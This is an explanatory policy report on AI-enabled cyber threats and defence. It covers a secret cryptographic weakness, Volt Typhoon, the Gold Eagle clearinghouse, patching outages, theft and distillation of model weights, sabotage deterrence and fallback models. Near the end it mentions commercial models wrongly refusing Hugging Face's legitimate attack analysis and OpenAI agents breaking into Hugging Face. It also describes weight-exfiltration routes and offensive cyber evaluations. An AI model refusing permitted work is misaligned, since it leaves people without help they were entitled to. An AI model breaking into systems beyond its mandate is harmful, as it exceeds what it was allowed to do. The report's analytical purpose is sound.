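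Pausing the research goes further than keeping results secret, because it leaves no new results to steal. Its main weakness is that it binds only the companies that agree to it. The joint statement noted that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in continuing, but the July attacks support the argument, because the work cost $100,000 and a rival with a comparable model could repeat it.

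Secret discoveries in cryptography may now be repeated much sooner than they once were. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, invented what is now called RSA, and the agency kept it secret. Three academics reinvented it four years later, in 1977. If OpenAI independently found the weakness Anthropic had found, the gap was only about a month. The companies say they found the weaknesses "separately", but EconoTimes describes OpenAI as reproducing Anthropic's result. Reproducing a result is much easier, because the team already knows that a weakness exists and roughly where to look.

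By that reasoning, the December warning helped rivals a little, since it confirmed that there was something to find. Naming the algorithm would help them more, but it would also help defenders. Without the name, a bank with thousands of systems can't tell which to upgrade first, and the maker of a device that will stay in use for 20 years can't tell whether its signatures are at risk. Investors had to guess too, and during the week of the warnings cryptocurrencies fell sharply while shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply.

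Secrecy about the algorithm harms users less than it would with an ordinary software flaw, because the remedy is the same whichever public-key method is weak. Both RSA and elliptic curves must eventually be replaced, since a large quantum computer would break either. A company that follows the NSA's advice will be protected without learning what Anthropic found. But following the advice takes money and staff, and managers who don't know how serious the problem is will find it easier to delay. Whitehouse complained that some organisations already treated Britain's deadlines as optional.

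Another problem is that the NSA, which collects foreign communications, had the companies' reports for weeks or months before the public heard anything. An attack that needs enormous computing power is close to Hayden's example of a weakness that only the United States could exploit. No public evidence suggests that the agency has used the discoveries for spying or delayed its warning to do so, and VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than the companies had expected. But nobody has said whether the Vulnerabilities Equities Process covers a mathematical weakness that a company reports to the government, so it isn't clear that anyone outside the NSA had a formal say.

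It is easy to justify withholding the attack method for now, but harder to justify withholding the name of the affected algorithm, especially since the New York Times has published a likely candidate. The government could name the affected encryption methods and key sizes while keeping the attack secret, and set a date for releasing the rest. Cryptographers could then check the claim once the most important systems had switched to other encryption, and everyone else would know how long they had to switch.

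## Defending critical infrastructure as part of national security planning

Private companies and local governments own most of the power grids, water systems, banks and phone networks in the United States, so the NSA can urge a bank to change its encryption, but only the bank can make the change. For years officials treated hacks of this infrastructure mainly as crimes or business problems. They now also treat them as possible preparation for war, largely because of a Chinese hacking group that Microsoft named Volt Typhoon.

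### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft reported that Volt Typhoon had broken into communications companies, utilities and other organisations on Guam and elsewhere in the United States. Guam is an American island in the western Pacific, and its naval and air bases would be important in a war over Taiwan. The bases rely on civilian power and communications, and troops from the mainland would pass through civilian ports and airports. An enemy could therefore slow down the US military by attacking only civilian computer systems.

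CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) gave more detail in February 2024. The hackers had entered communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had stayed in some of them for at least five years. They usually got in through a flaw in a router, firewall or similar device. The flaw was sometimes a zero-day, but often a patch was already available. They then stole administrators' passwords and used tools built into Windows, so they looked like ordinary staff. In one network they could reach saved connections to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

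The agencies had high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment during a crisis or war. They inferred this from what the hackers broke into and what they took. A small water utility has few secrets that would interest a foreign government, and the hackers collected diagrams and documents about switches and control systems.

The evidence for the break-ins is strong because Microsoft, several security companies and five governments described the same methods. The evidence for their purpose is weaker, since nobody has published a Chinese order or plan and Volt Typhoon isn't known to have switched anything off. The agencies did not name the victims or say how many there were, but the Washington Post, relying on officials and security experts, put the number at about two dozen in one year. China denies involvement and has called Volt Typhoon a ransomware gang. In April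 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as an indirect admission, but the newspaper's sources were unnamed.

A government can want access to an enemy's power grid without having decided to use it. The United States has reportedly placed code in Russia's grid to deter attacks on its own grid. So officials are probably right that China wants the option of disrupting infrastructure in wartime, but the public record can't show when China would use it, or whether the result would be a long blackout or a few hours of confusion.

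Faster patching would block many of the ways Volt Typhoon broke in, but it wouldn't remove an intruder who already has an administrator's password. It also can't help with devices that no longer get patches. The FBI had to remotely delete the group's malware from hundreds of old routers in American homes and small offices, and manufacturers had stopped updating most of those routers.

### Gold Eagle

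The June executive order that invited developers to submit their models for testing also dealt with defence. It directed CISA to speed up the protection of civilian government systems, and within days the agency set patching deadlines as short as three days for the most dangerous flaws, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The deadlines bind federal agencies but not private utilities.

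For everyone else, the order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse that would find and check software flaws and coordinate patches. AI companies and infrastructure operators would take part voluntarily. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, said the administration was bringing "a wartime footing to the cyber domain". The departments of the Treasury, Homeland Security and War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) run it together. Treasury leads, partly because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

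Suppose an engineer at a power company uses an AI model to examine an open-source program that collects electricity meter readings, and the model reports a serious flaw. The engineer can write directly to the program's maintainers, as most people who find flaws do, or submit the flaw to Gold Eagle through VINCE, a reporting platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute built. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch that anyone may use it, and the law firm Steptoe notes that people who submit flaws can stay anonymous.

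Gold Eagle's software first looks for duplicate reports and helps check that the flaw is real. According to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), a report that passes becomes a case in VINCE. Staff at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has handled disclosures for decades, may then coordinate with the affected product's maker. CISA has since been moving its own cases to a new platform. According to CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon*, anyone who wants CISA to act must report through the new platform after 17 November.

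A senior White House official told reporters that "a team of industry and government engineers" decides which flaws to address first and works on fixes, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The government has not published the names of the companies on this team or the criteria they use. The companies' identities matter because a company that helps rank flaws can see its competitors' unpatched ones and might want its own fixed first.

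There is also no public rule on which operators would hear about the flaw in the meter program before a patch exists. CISA normally publishes a flaw at the same time as the software's maker and the finder, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, so most users learn of it only then. Gold Eagle also aims to deliver checked flaws to federal agencies and infrastructure operators, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. In July its administrators were still building a way to do this without leaks. An early warning would let a power company disconnect the meter program until the patch arrived, but a warning to a thousand companies would probably leak.

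Gold Eagle also can't make anyone fix a vulnerability. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as a way to coordinate. If the maintainers of the meter program are volunteers with no time, the government can offer help but can't order a patch.

### Whether spies may use a submitted flaw

The order, as printed in the Federal Register, required the Treasury to consult the NSA's director when setting up the clearinghouse, which the Pentagon helps run. Neither the order nor the White House's announcement addresses whether the NSA can see submitted flaws, or whether it may use one while the software's maker works on a patch.

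An older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, offers some protection. It lets companies share threat information, including flaws, with the government and each other, and federal agencies may use that information only for purposes listed in the law, most of which are defensive. But the list includes preventing a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, and an agency could argue that hacking a terrorist group fits. The law also may not cover every report to Gold Eagle. Wiley's lawyers advise companies that are unsure to look for protection in contracts or in the administration's policies.

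The Vulnerabilities Equities Process would add little, because it doesn't require a review once the maker knows about a flaw, and Gold Eagle exists to tell makers about flaws. The NSA could then use the meter flaw until users installed the patch, unless the 2015 law stopped it.

The intelligence agencies would lose little from a written ban on using submitted flaws offensively, since makers will soon patch most of them anyway. The ban would also give finders a reason to trust the system. It would be awkward if somebody reported a flaw that the NSA already held, because the ban would end an operation already under way. But the report would prove that somebody else has the flaw, so under its own "nobody but us" test the agency should give it up. Officials could also compare Gold Eagle's reports with the government's secret holdings to measure directly how often flaws are rediscovered.

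### Results to date

At the launch, officials said Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking flaws, but the White House gave no figures. The government does not appear to have published, by early December, how many reports had arrived, were real or led to patches. Mayer Brown (2026) was still listing basic questions about the programme two weeks after the launch, and the experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive a month after the launch couldn't tell how much good it would do.

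Some security experts thought the clearinghouse was solving the wrong problem. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, said the worry about false reports was "probably a bit outdated", because organisations had become much better at sorting real flaws from invented ones. Katie Moussouris pointed out that researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like, so the clearinghouse can prevent duplicated work only among participants. She thought it could more realistically stop government agencies from duplicating each other's scans.

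The experts were most hopeful about patches. The government knows from its spying which industries foreign hackers are targeting, information that a volunteer who maintains a software library lacks. The government could tell developers which of 50 open bugs to fix first, and tell a utility that can't patch an old controller how to shield it instead.

Alex Stamos, the security chief of Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in. The Linux Foundation, Chainguard, and IBM with Red Hat had each started a similar programme within a few months. Those programmes could do much of the checking and patching, but they lack classified intelligence about what foreign militaries are targeting, which is the main thing the government can add.

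### Who can use Mythos 5

The June order also directed CISA to help operators such as "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". It set no numerical target or deadline, and it did not require Anthropic or anyone else to supply a model.

Access to Mythos 5 has depended on being on an approved list, first Anthropic's and then the government's. On 22 June, while the export order still kept the model offline, the Five Eyes countries jointly called for stronger defences against AI-enabled attacks. Four days later, the Commerce Department restored access for its trusted partners, but it published no criteria for choosing them, so a water utility could not tell whether it qualified.

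At the end of August, more than 100 technology, security and financial companies asked governments and AI developers to give infrastructure operators wider access to defensive models, according to IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026). Many of the signatories sell security products or AI and would gain from any resulting spending, but they are also well placed to see how poorly some of their customers are defended.

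A rural hospital has a less obvious use for Mythos 5, because it buys its software and usually can't see the source code. If the model found a flaw in an infusion pump, only the pump's maker could fix it, so giving the model to the maker would protect every hospital that uses the pump. A hospital would get more from a weaker model that finds forgotten computers on its network, checks its settings and reads its logs for signs of an intruder like Volt Typhoon. This makes selective access easier to justify, so long as the makers of pumps, water controllers and grid equipment are among those selected, which outsiders can't check without a public list.

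Defending critical infrastructure is somewhat urgent because China may soon have models as good at hacking. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments expect China to have them within slightly less than a year, if it doesn't already.

### CISA's capacity

CISA, which is supposed to do much of this work, shrank from about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 by the end of the year. Stamos accused the administration of ending an important forum for working with industry and freezing many of the agency's partnerships with infrastructure operators. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, said that CISA was issuing fewer alerts and that the standards agency NIST now supplies context for only some newly published flaws. He blamed lower "staffing and dollars" for both changes, according to Roll Call's *Cyber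 information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

In September CISA stopped publishing its weekly summary of new software flaws. The agency said it wanted to help companies sort through the flood of reports (Geller, 2026, *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*). A month earlier, its acting director, Nick Andersen, had called for "ruthless prioritization." This makes sense because a list of more than 2,000 flaws a week is no use to a utility with one computer technician. But CISA has lost nearly a third of its staff and would have had to cut something anyway, and choosing the most dangerous flaws takes more skill than listing all of them. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led the agency's response to vulnerabilities, was also leaving (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

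The CERT Coordination Center may also be understaffed. Moussouris said it lacked the money for enough analysts to handle a programme of Gold Eagle's size, and reports could wait weeks or months to be read. AI can remove duplicate reports, but a person still has to persuade a reluctant vendor to write a patch.

### The 2015 information-sharing law

Gold Eagle depends on the 2015 law to reassure companies. A company that follows the law's rules can share threat information without being sued for it or accused of colluding with competitors. The law also partly limits regulators from using the information against the company. In July a senior White House official said that without the law, the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

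Congress has let the law lapse twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026. The February renewal applied retroactively, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, another Wiley alert. That helps a company that shared information during a lapse, but its lawyers couldn't have counted on it at the time. Another stopgap moved the expiry to 11 December 2026. On 8 December the House introduced a funding bill that would extend the law again as part of a package running to 19 March, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026).

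Both parties support a long renewal of the cyber threat-sharing law. The obstacle has been Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible. He wants the same bill to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks and utilities have asked Congress to use the annual defence bill to extend the law through 2035. A long renewal may become easier in January, when Democrats take over the Senate and Paul loses the chair.

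After the second lapse, the think tank CNAS argued in *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) that repeated expiry was undermining the certainty companies need. The visible damage has been modest so far. Daniel said he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty had discouraged new organisations from starting. Companies that have shared threat data for ten years have contracts and habits to fall back on. But Gold Eagle needs newcomers, and it asks them to share unfixed flaws, which are more sensitive than threat data.

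Banks have particular reason to hesitate before submitting flaws to Gold Eagle. A cybersecurity lawyer warned that doing so could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits, according to Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*. If a bank reports a flaw in its own systems in March and criminals use it in May, its customers' lawyers will ask what the bank did in the meantime.

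### Repairs fall behind discovery

Even perfect sharing of information about software flaws would only add to the backlog of repairs. By late May, maintainers had patched only about 14% of the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. That share will have risen since, because many of the reports were recent, but reports of new flaws have also come in faster.

Attackers are also quicker than software makers. Mandiant found in March that patches came an average of seven days after exploits. If a typical owner then took Healey's average of 243 days to install the patch, it would be exposed for about 250 days. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different samples and many flaws are never exploited. By comparison, federal agencies now get three days to fix the worst flaws.

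Utilities have better reasons than most organizations for installing software updates slowly. A water company can't restart the computer that controls its pumps whenever an update appears. Some control systems run for years between planned shutdowns, and a manufacturer may refuse to support a machine if the owner installs an update the manufacturer hasn't tested.

Ranking the flaws would help much more than getting everyone to work faster. At the 0.23% exploitation rate that Google found, only about 25 of the 10,740 flaws published in August would be exploited, and a typical utility would use only a few of the affected products. Nobody can identify the 25 in advance, but even a list of 500 that contained nearly all of them would cut the work by 95%. This is the strongest argument for Gold Eagle, which could test it by publishing how its rankings compared with later attacks.

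### The November outages

In November 2026 a series of large outages hit American banks, airlines, technology companies and government agencies. On 17 November the network that NSA employees use to share classified information went down. *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that it appeared to be working again by 20 November. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, attributed the failure to patching flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources who agreed with him.

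Three weeks earlier, CISA had given civilian agencies two days to fix PHP flaws that hackers were already using. The flaws could let an attacker take over a web server without a password, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws*. CISA's directives don't cover the NSA's classified systems, but the NSA would have had the same reason to hurry.

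The evidence is weaker for the other outages. Starks (2026), in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, reports that officials and lawmakers came to believe that a rush to patch flaws found by AI had probably fuelled them. Tangermann (2026) cites a Washington Sun report in which a congressional official said that organisations were pushing through more patches at once than their systems could take. The headline of Tangermann's article, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, goes well beyond what the sources said. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, gave a slightly different explanation, blaming new technology on top of "really old computer systems". According to the Associated Press, Microsoft said that its outage did not stem from AI. Rushed patching probably caused some of the failures, but nobody can say how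 many without technical reports from the companies.

The NSA outage does show that quick patching carries its own risk, and a made-up example shows how an operator might weigh it. Suppose a utility needs two weeks to test a patch, and installing it untested has a 2% chance of causing a one-day outage. The expected loss from skipping the test is 0.02 days of service. If attackers are already using the flaw, the chance of an attack in those two weeks might be 0.5%, and an attack might stop service for 20 days. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.1 days, so the utility should install the patch at once. For an ordinary flaw, with a 0.01% chance of attack, the expected loss from waiting is only 0.002 days, so the utility should test first. Treating every serious flaw as an emergency would therefore cause more outages than it prevented, which is another reason the ranking matters so much.

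### A central target

Several critics worry that the Gold Eagle programme will attract the hackers it is meant to stop. Moussouris asked why anyone would attack a thousand software projects if they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". The think tank FDD, which supports the programme, made the same point in *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch* (2026). It recommended strict limits on access and continuous monitoring from the start.

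The Shadow Brokers' theft shows that even the NSA can lose such a collection, so good security only partly answers the concern about theft. A better answer is that Gold Eagle will hold few of the world's unpatched flaws, because reporting is voluntary, unlike under the Chinese and European laws, and most people will keep going to the software's maker first. But Lorenc expects finders to use Gold Eagle when a flaw "needs national coordination", so the few it holds would include some of the worst. Its administrators could reduce the danger by deleting the technical details once the maker has them and keeping only a record of the case.

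### Trust and oversight

The government has not named the companies that take part in Gold Eagle, although Anthropic has said it would take part. It also hasn't explained how it protects the data, and Congress never voted on the clearinghouse. Officials can reasonably argue that details of unpatched flaws must stay secret and that a list of participants could help attackers choose targets, but these reasons don't justify withholding aggregate figures or the rules on who may see a report.

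The secrecy may also reduce the number of reports. *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, from GovCIO Media & Research, cites Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, as saying that companies had seen little detail about how the government would protect them if they voluntarily reported a flaw. They would be most reluctant to report flaws that had no fix. Moussouris added that researchers and makers had built trust with CERT/CC and CISA over decades, and that the Treasury had no such relationships. CISA helps run the programme, which partly addresses this concern, provided the agency keeps enough experienced staff for people to know whom they are dealing with.

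### Small operators

Large banks and cloud companies can use frontier models, hire experts and join any lists the government draws up. A town's water department may have one person who looks after the computers among other duties. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, argues that sharing will "level the playing field", because small operators would receive findings they could not have produced themselves.

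Small operators need people to act on reports of software flaws, as well as the reports themselves. A water department can do little with a warning about a flaw in a pump controller if nobody there knows whether it owns that model. States could supply some of the missing staff. In August, California announced a programme to help find flaws, strengthen networks and respond to attacks, covering critical infrastructure as well as the state's own systems.

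The electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, serves the town and one of its neighbours. The hacking group Volt Typhoon was in its network for more than 300 days and took data about the layout of its grid, according to Dragos, a security company that helped remove the hackers. The utility learned of the break-in when the FBI called.

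## How rivals and allies respond

When one state restricts a frontier model, other states look for ways around the restriction. A rival can steal the weights, copy the model's abilities or try to sabotage its successor. An ally can ask for guaranteed access or prepare to manage without it.

### Stealing the weights

A thief with a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards or permission. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND described 38 ways to steal them, including bribing employees and tampering with hardware before delivery. They defined five security levels according to the strongest attacker each one should stop:

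| Level | Attacker | RAND's example of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading spy agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

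The lowest levels require little more than ordinary good practice. At level 3, a company keeps every copy of the weights on a few monitored machines, lets few employees access them and watches for disloyal staff. The highest levels require isolated networks, physical limits on how much data can leave, and special hardware that runs the model without exposing the weights. RAND concluded that no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

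Limiting how fast data can leave a network makes model weights harder to steal because the files are large. The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, and would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. A thief could copy that much in about eight hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need 32 days at one megabyte a second, which gives the developer far more time to notice. The limit doesn't stop an insider from copying files to a portable drive, which is how Peter Williams took exploits from Trenchant's isolated network.

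The best-known leaks of weights came from people who had permission to use them. In 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model with researchers, and someone soon posted the weights online. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of Mistral, a French developer, leaked one of Mistral's older models. Spies have also taken secrets other than model weights. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was working with Chinese companies. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a spy agency would keep a successful theft quiet and the developer might never notice it.

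In December 2026 the NSA said foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" American AI companies' "models, research, and people" (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency said it was working with the companies to defend against this, but did not name them, describe the work or say whether any spy had succeeded. It can offer the companies information they lack, because it may learn from foreign communications which employees or systems a rival is targeting.

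The partnership gives the NSA more influence over the companies than it already has from helping to test their models. If the agency helps guard a developer's systems, it may learn about unreleased models earlier than the voluntary testing framework provides for. Neither side has published the terms, so the public can't tell what limits apply.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In April 2026 a White House memo accused groups based mainly in China of doing this on an "industrial" scale. An article in Lawfare quotes the memo's claim that they used tens of thousands of accounts to avoid detection. In response, the government mostly promised to share information and help companies coordinate, which the article calls underwhelming. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according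 to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of making distillation the core of their development strategy. They said Moonshot had copied from 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train its Kimi K2 and K3 models. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the companies spread their requests across many accounts, cloud services and resellers. The agencies believe that Chinese leaders tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it.

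Three agencies have named six companies, which is stronger evidence than a complaint from a competitor, and American developers can see the requests in their own records. But Moonshot had little time to copy from Fable 5, as it is accused of doing. When it released Kimi K3 on 16 July, Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to the public for only about 18 days in total, before and after the June shutdown. If Moonshot did copy from Fable 5, it probably did so late in K3's training, and most of K3's ability came from elsewhere.

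Distillation also transfers only what the original model outputs. Fable 5's safeguards block most hacking requests, so a copier would learn more from it about ordinary programming than about exploits. This could help explain why Kimi K3 did much better on general tasks than on hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* makes the same connection. Safeguards against misuse may therefore slow copying too. Bans based on nationality seem to do less, since Anthropic's terms already barred Chinese companies.

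### Sabotage as a deterrent

A state that can't steal or copy a rival's model might try to stop the rival from building it. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a state to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world through AI, because waiting would be too dangerous. If every state knows this, none should try to dominate. They named the situation *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

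*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a series of increasingly severe actions that a state could take against a rival's AI project under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The state would start by spying on the project, then secretly disrupt training with cyberattacks. If that failed, it could openly attack power stations or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. The paper claims that MAIM already describes the position of the great powers. To make MAIM more stable, it proposes that states explain in advance what they would do, build data centres far from cities and consider inspections.

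Deterrence of this kind requires a state to detect the dangerous project in time. Satellite images can show a huge data centre but not what is being trained there. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that a state watching chips and buildings could miss an advance that came from better algorithms. Even a spy with the full training plan for Claude Mythos Preview might not have predicted how well it could hack, because Anthropic hadn't trained it specifically for hacking.

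Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that spies can get inside AI companies, which have many employees and weak security. If they are right, better security would undermine deterrence. A company that reached RAND's security level 5 would protect its weights but leave foreign governments unsure of its progress. A frightened government that can't see what a rival is doing may assume the worst.

Sabotage can be hard to tell from an accident. Secret sabotage avoids open conflict, but it can't warn a rival who thinks the equipment failed by accident. A state can also mistake an accident for sabotage. If a failure like the NSA's November outage had ruined an important training run during a crisis over Taiwan, American officials might well have suspected China.

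The threat of open attack is hard to believe for a different reason. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM it would have to strike first, perhaps against a nuclear power, because of what a model might become. The strike might also achieve little, because developers save copies of a model during training and could resume on other machines unless the attacker destroyed those copies too.

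No state is publicly confirmed to have sabotaged a rival's frontier model. Deterrence may be working, but a simpler explanation is that no state has yet felt threatened enough. Chinese companies have stayed about half a year behind in hacking ability, and copying a rival is much safer than bombing it. States would have more reason to consider sabotage if one country began to pull away quickly, for example because its models were automating AI research, since a six-month lead might then look permanent.

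### Access that another government can withdraw

Most countries have no frontier AI developer and no prospect of sabotaging one elsewhere. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, users in allied countries lost access along with everyone else. That August, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey in Britain argued in *Sovereign by necessity?* that access to the best models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence and that this access can now clearly be revoked.

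An index by the think tank CNAS found that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI and produce all 50 of the top-ranked models. A customer can't escape this dependence by changing cloud provider, because the June order applied to Anthropic and so cut off its models on every cloud at once. A contract also offers little protection when the law forces the supplier to stop.

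One comparison is with satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and after it stopped, it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though most of its governments were American allies. China and Russia also have their own systems. Together, the alternatives cost tens of billions of dollars.

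A European copy of Fable 5 would be harder to arrange, because a navigation system can stay useful for decades while a frontier model falls behind within months. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates of $1 billion to $3 billion to train a single frontier model in late 2027. They conclude that countries starting with little AI capability shouldn't try. They recommend several cheaper layers of protection instead:

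- agreements with the United States that promise published criteria, advance notice and exemptions for allies
- domestic computers that can run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars
- a national body to test models, with enough trained staff to run them, for tens of millions of dollars a year
- shared computing centres for countries that can't afford their own
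- continued spending on basic security, such as patching and passwords

They also propose that important organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and regularly practise switching to an open-weight model run in their own country. In practice the only two producing countries are the United States and China. The United Arab Emirates had to limit its cooperation with China to get American chips, so a country may be unable to use suppliers from both.

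The diplomatic layer is the weakest. Commerce gave Anthropic about 90 minutes' notice in June, and a future administration could decide that a new danger overrides any promise of notice. Woodward and Rogoyski's account of Galileo suggests that allies never fully trust such promises. An agreement would still be worth having because it could get hospitals and security agencies exempted sooner, but on the evening of a cutoff, only a model already running on a country's own computers would keep working.

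### How governments reacted to the shutdown

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight, according to a Peterson Institute article that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Spending caused by the shutdown is harder to identify, because Europe's largest programmes predate it. In February 2025 the EU announced InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion. The money is supposed to help build four or five computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Those chips will be imported, so the centres will protect Europe more against losing access to a model than against losing access to American hardware.

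Britain had also started before June. It has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and in April 2026 it launched a £500 million investment phase for its Sovereign AI Unit, which supports domestic companies. A group of British companies is training an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that uses about 5 megawatts of electricity. A single frontier training cluster uses 25 to 35 times as much.

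Britain knows more about frontier AI models than most countries because its AI Security Institute gets early access to many of them. That helps it judge whether a fallback is good enough, but it didn't keep Fable 5 available to British users. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic.

Their argument relies heavily on one shutdown, as they acknowledge. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 within three weeks, which a country might reasonably treat as an inconvenience. Another shutdown would be more dangerous if it came during a wave of attacks or lasted as long as a trade dispute. Keeping a fallback ready costs little compared with the damage either could cause.

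### How good the fallback is

In July 2026, while the platform Hugging Face was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents, commercial models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as hacking. Aspen Digital reports that Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. The incident shows that an open-weight model can be useful in an emergency even if it isn't the best one available.

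The same month, the British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly examined Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two tests. The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. The second, The Last Ones, is the 32-step simulated company network that UK AISI had used on Mythos Preview.

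| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average step reached in the simulated attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, such as crashing the browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the victim's machine, which is what an attacker most wants, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3 did complete the simulated attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times in ten for the strongest American models.

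Ten attempts are a small sample, and one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker making seven independent attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts are affordable, as the AI Security Institute estimated that one run on this network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6. In a real network, however, the failed attempts might alert somebody.

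The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so customers would see a smaller gap. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from trying to attack. A second evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, also found it much more reliable over long tasks than earlier open-weight models, but it solved none of the problems in Irregular's hardest set.

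These results are fairly encouraging for a hospital or ministry that has lost access to American models. Kimi K3 is probably good enough to check settings, read logs and review code, but it is a poor substitute for Mythos 5 at finding out whether a subtle flaw would let an attacker take control. It is also expensive to run. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips working together, so a country that has downloaded the weights still needs the hardware before it has a fallback.

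### Kimi K3.1 Pro

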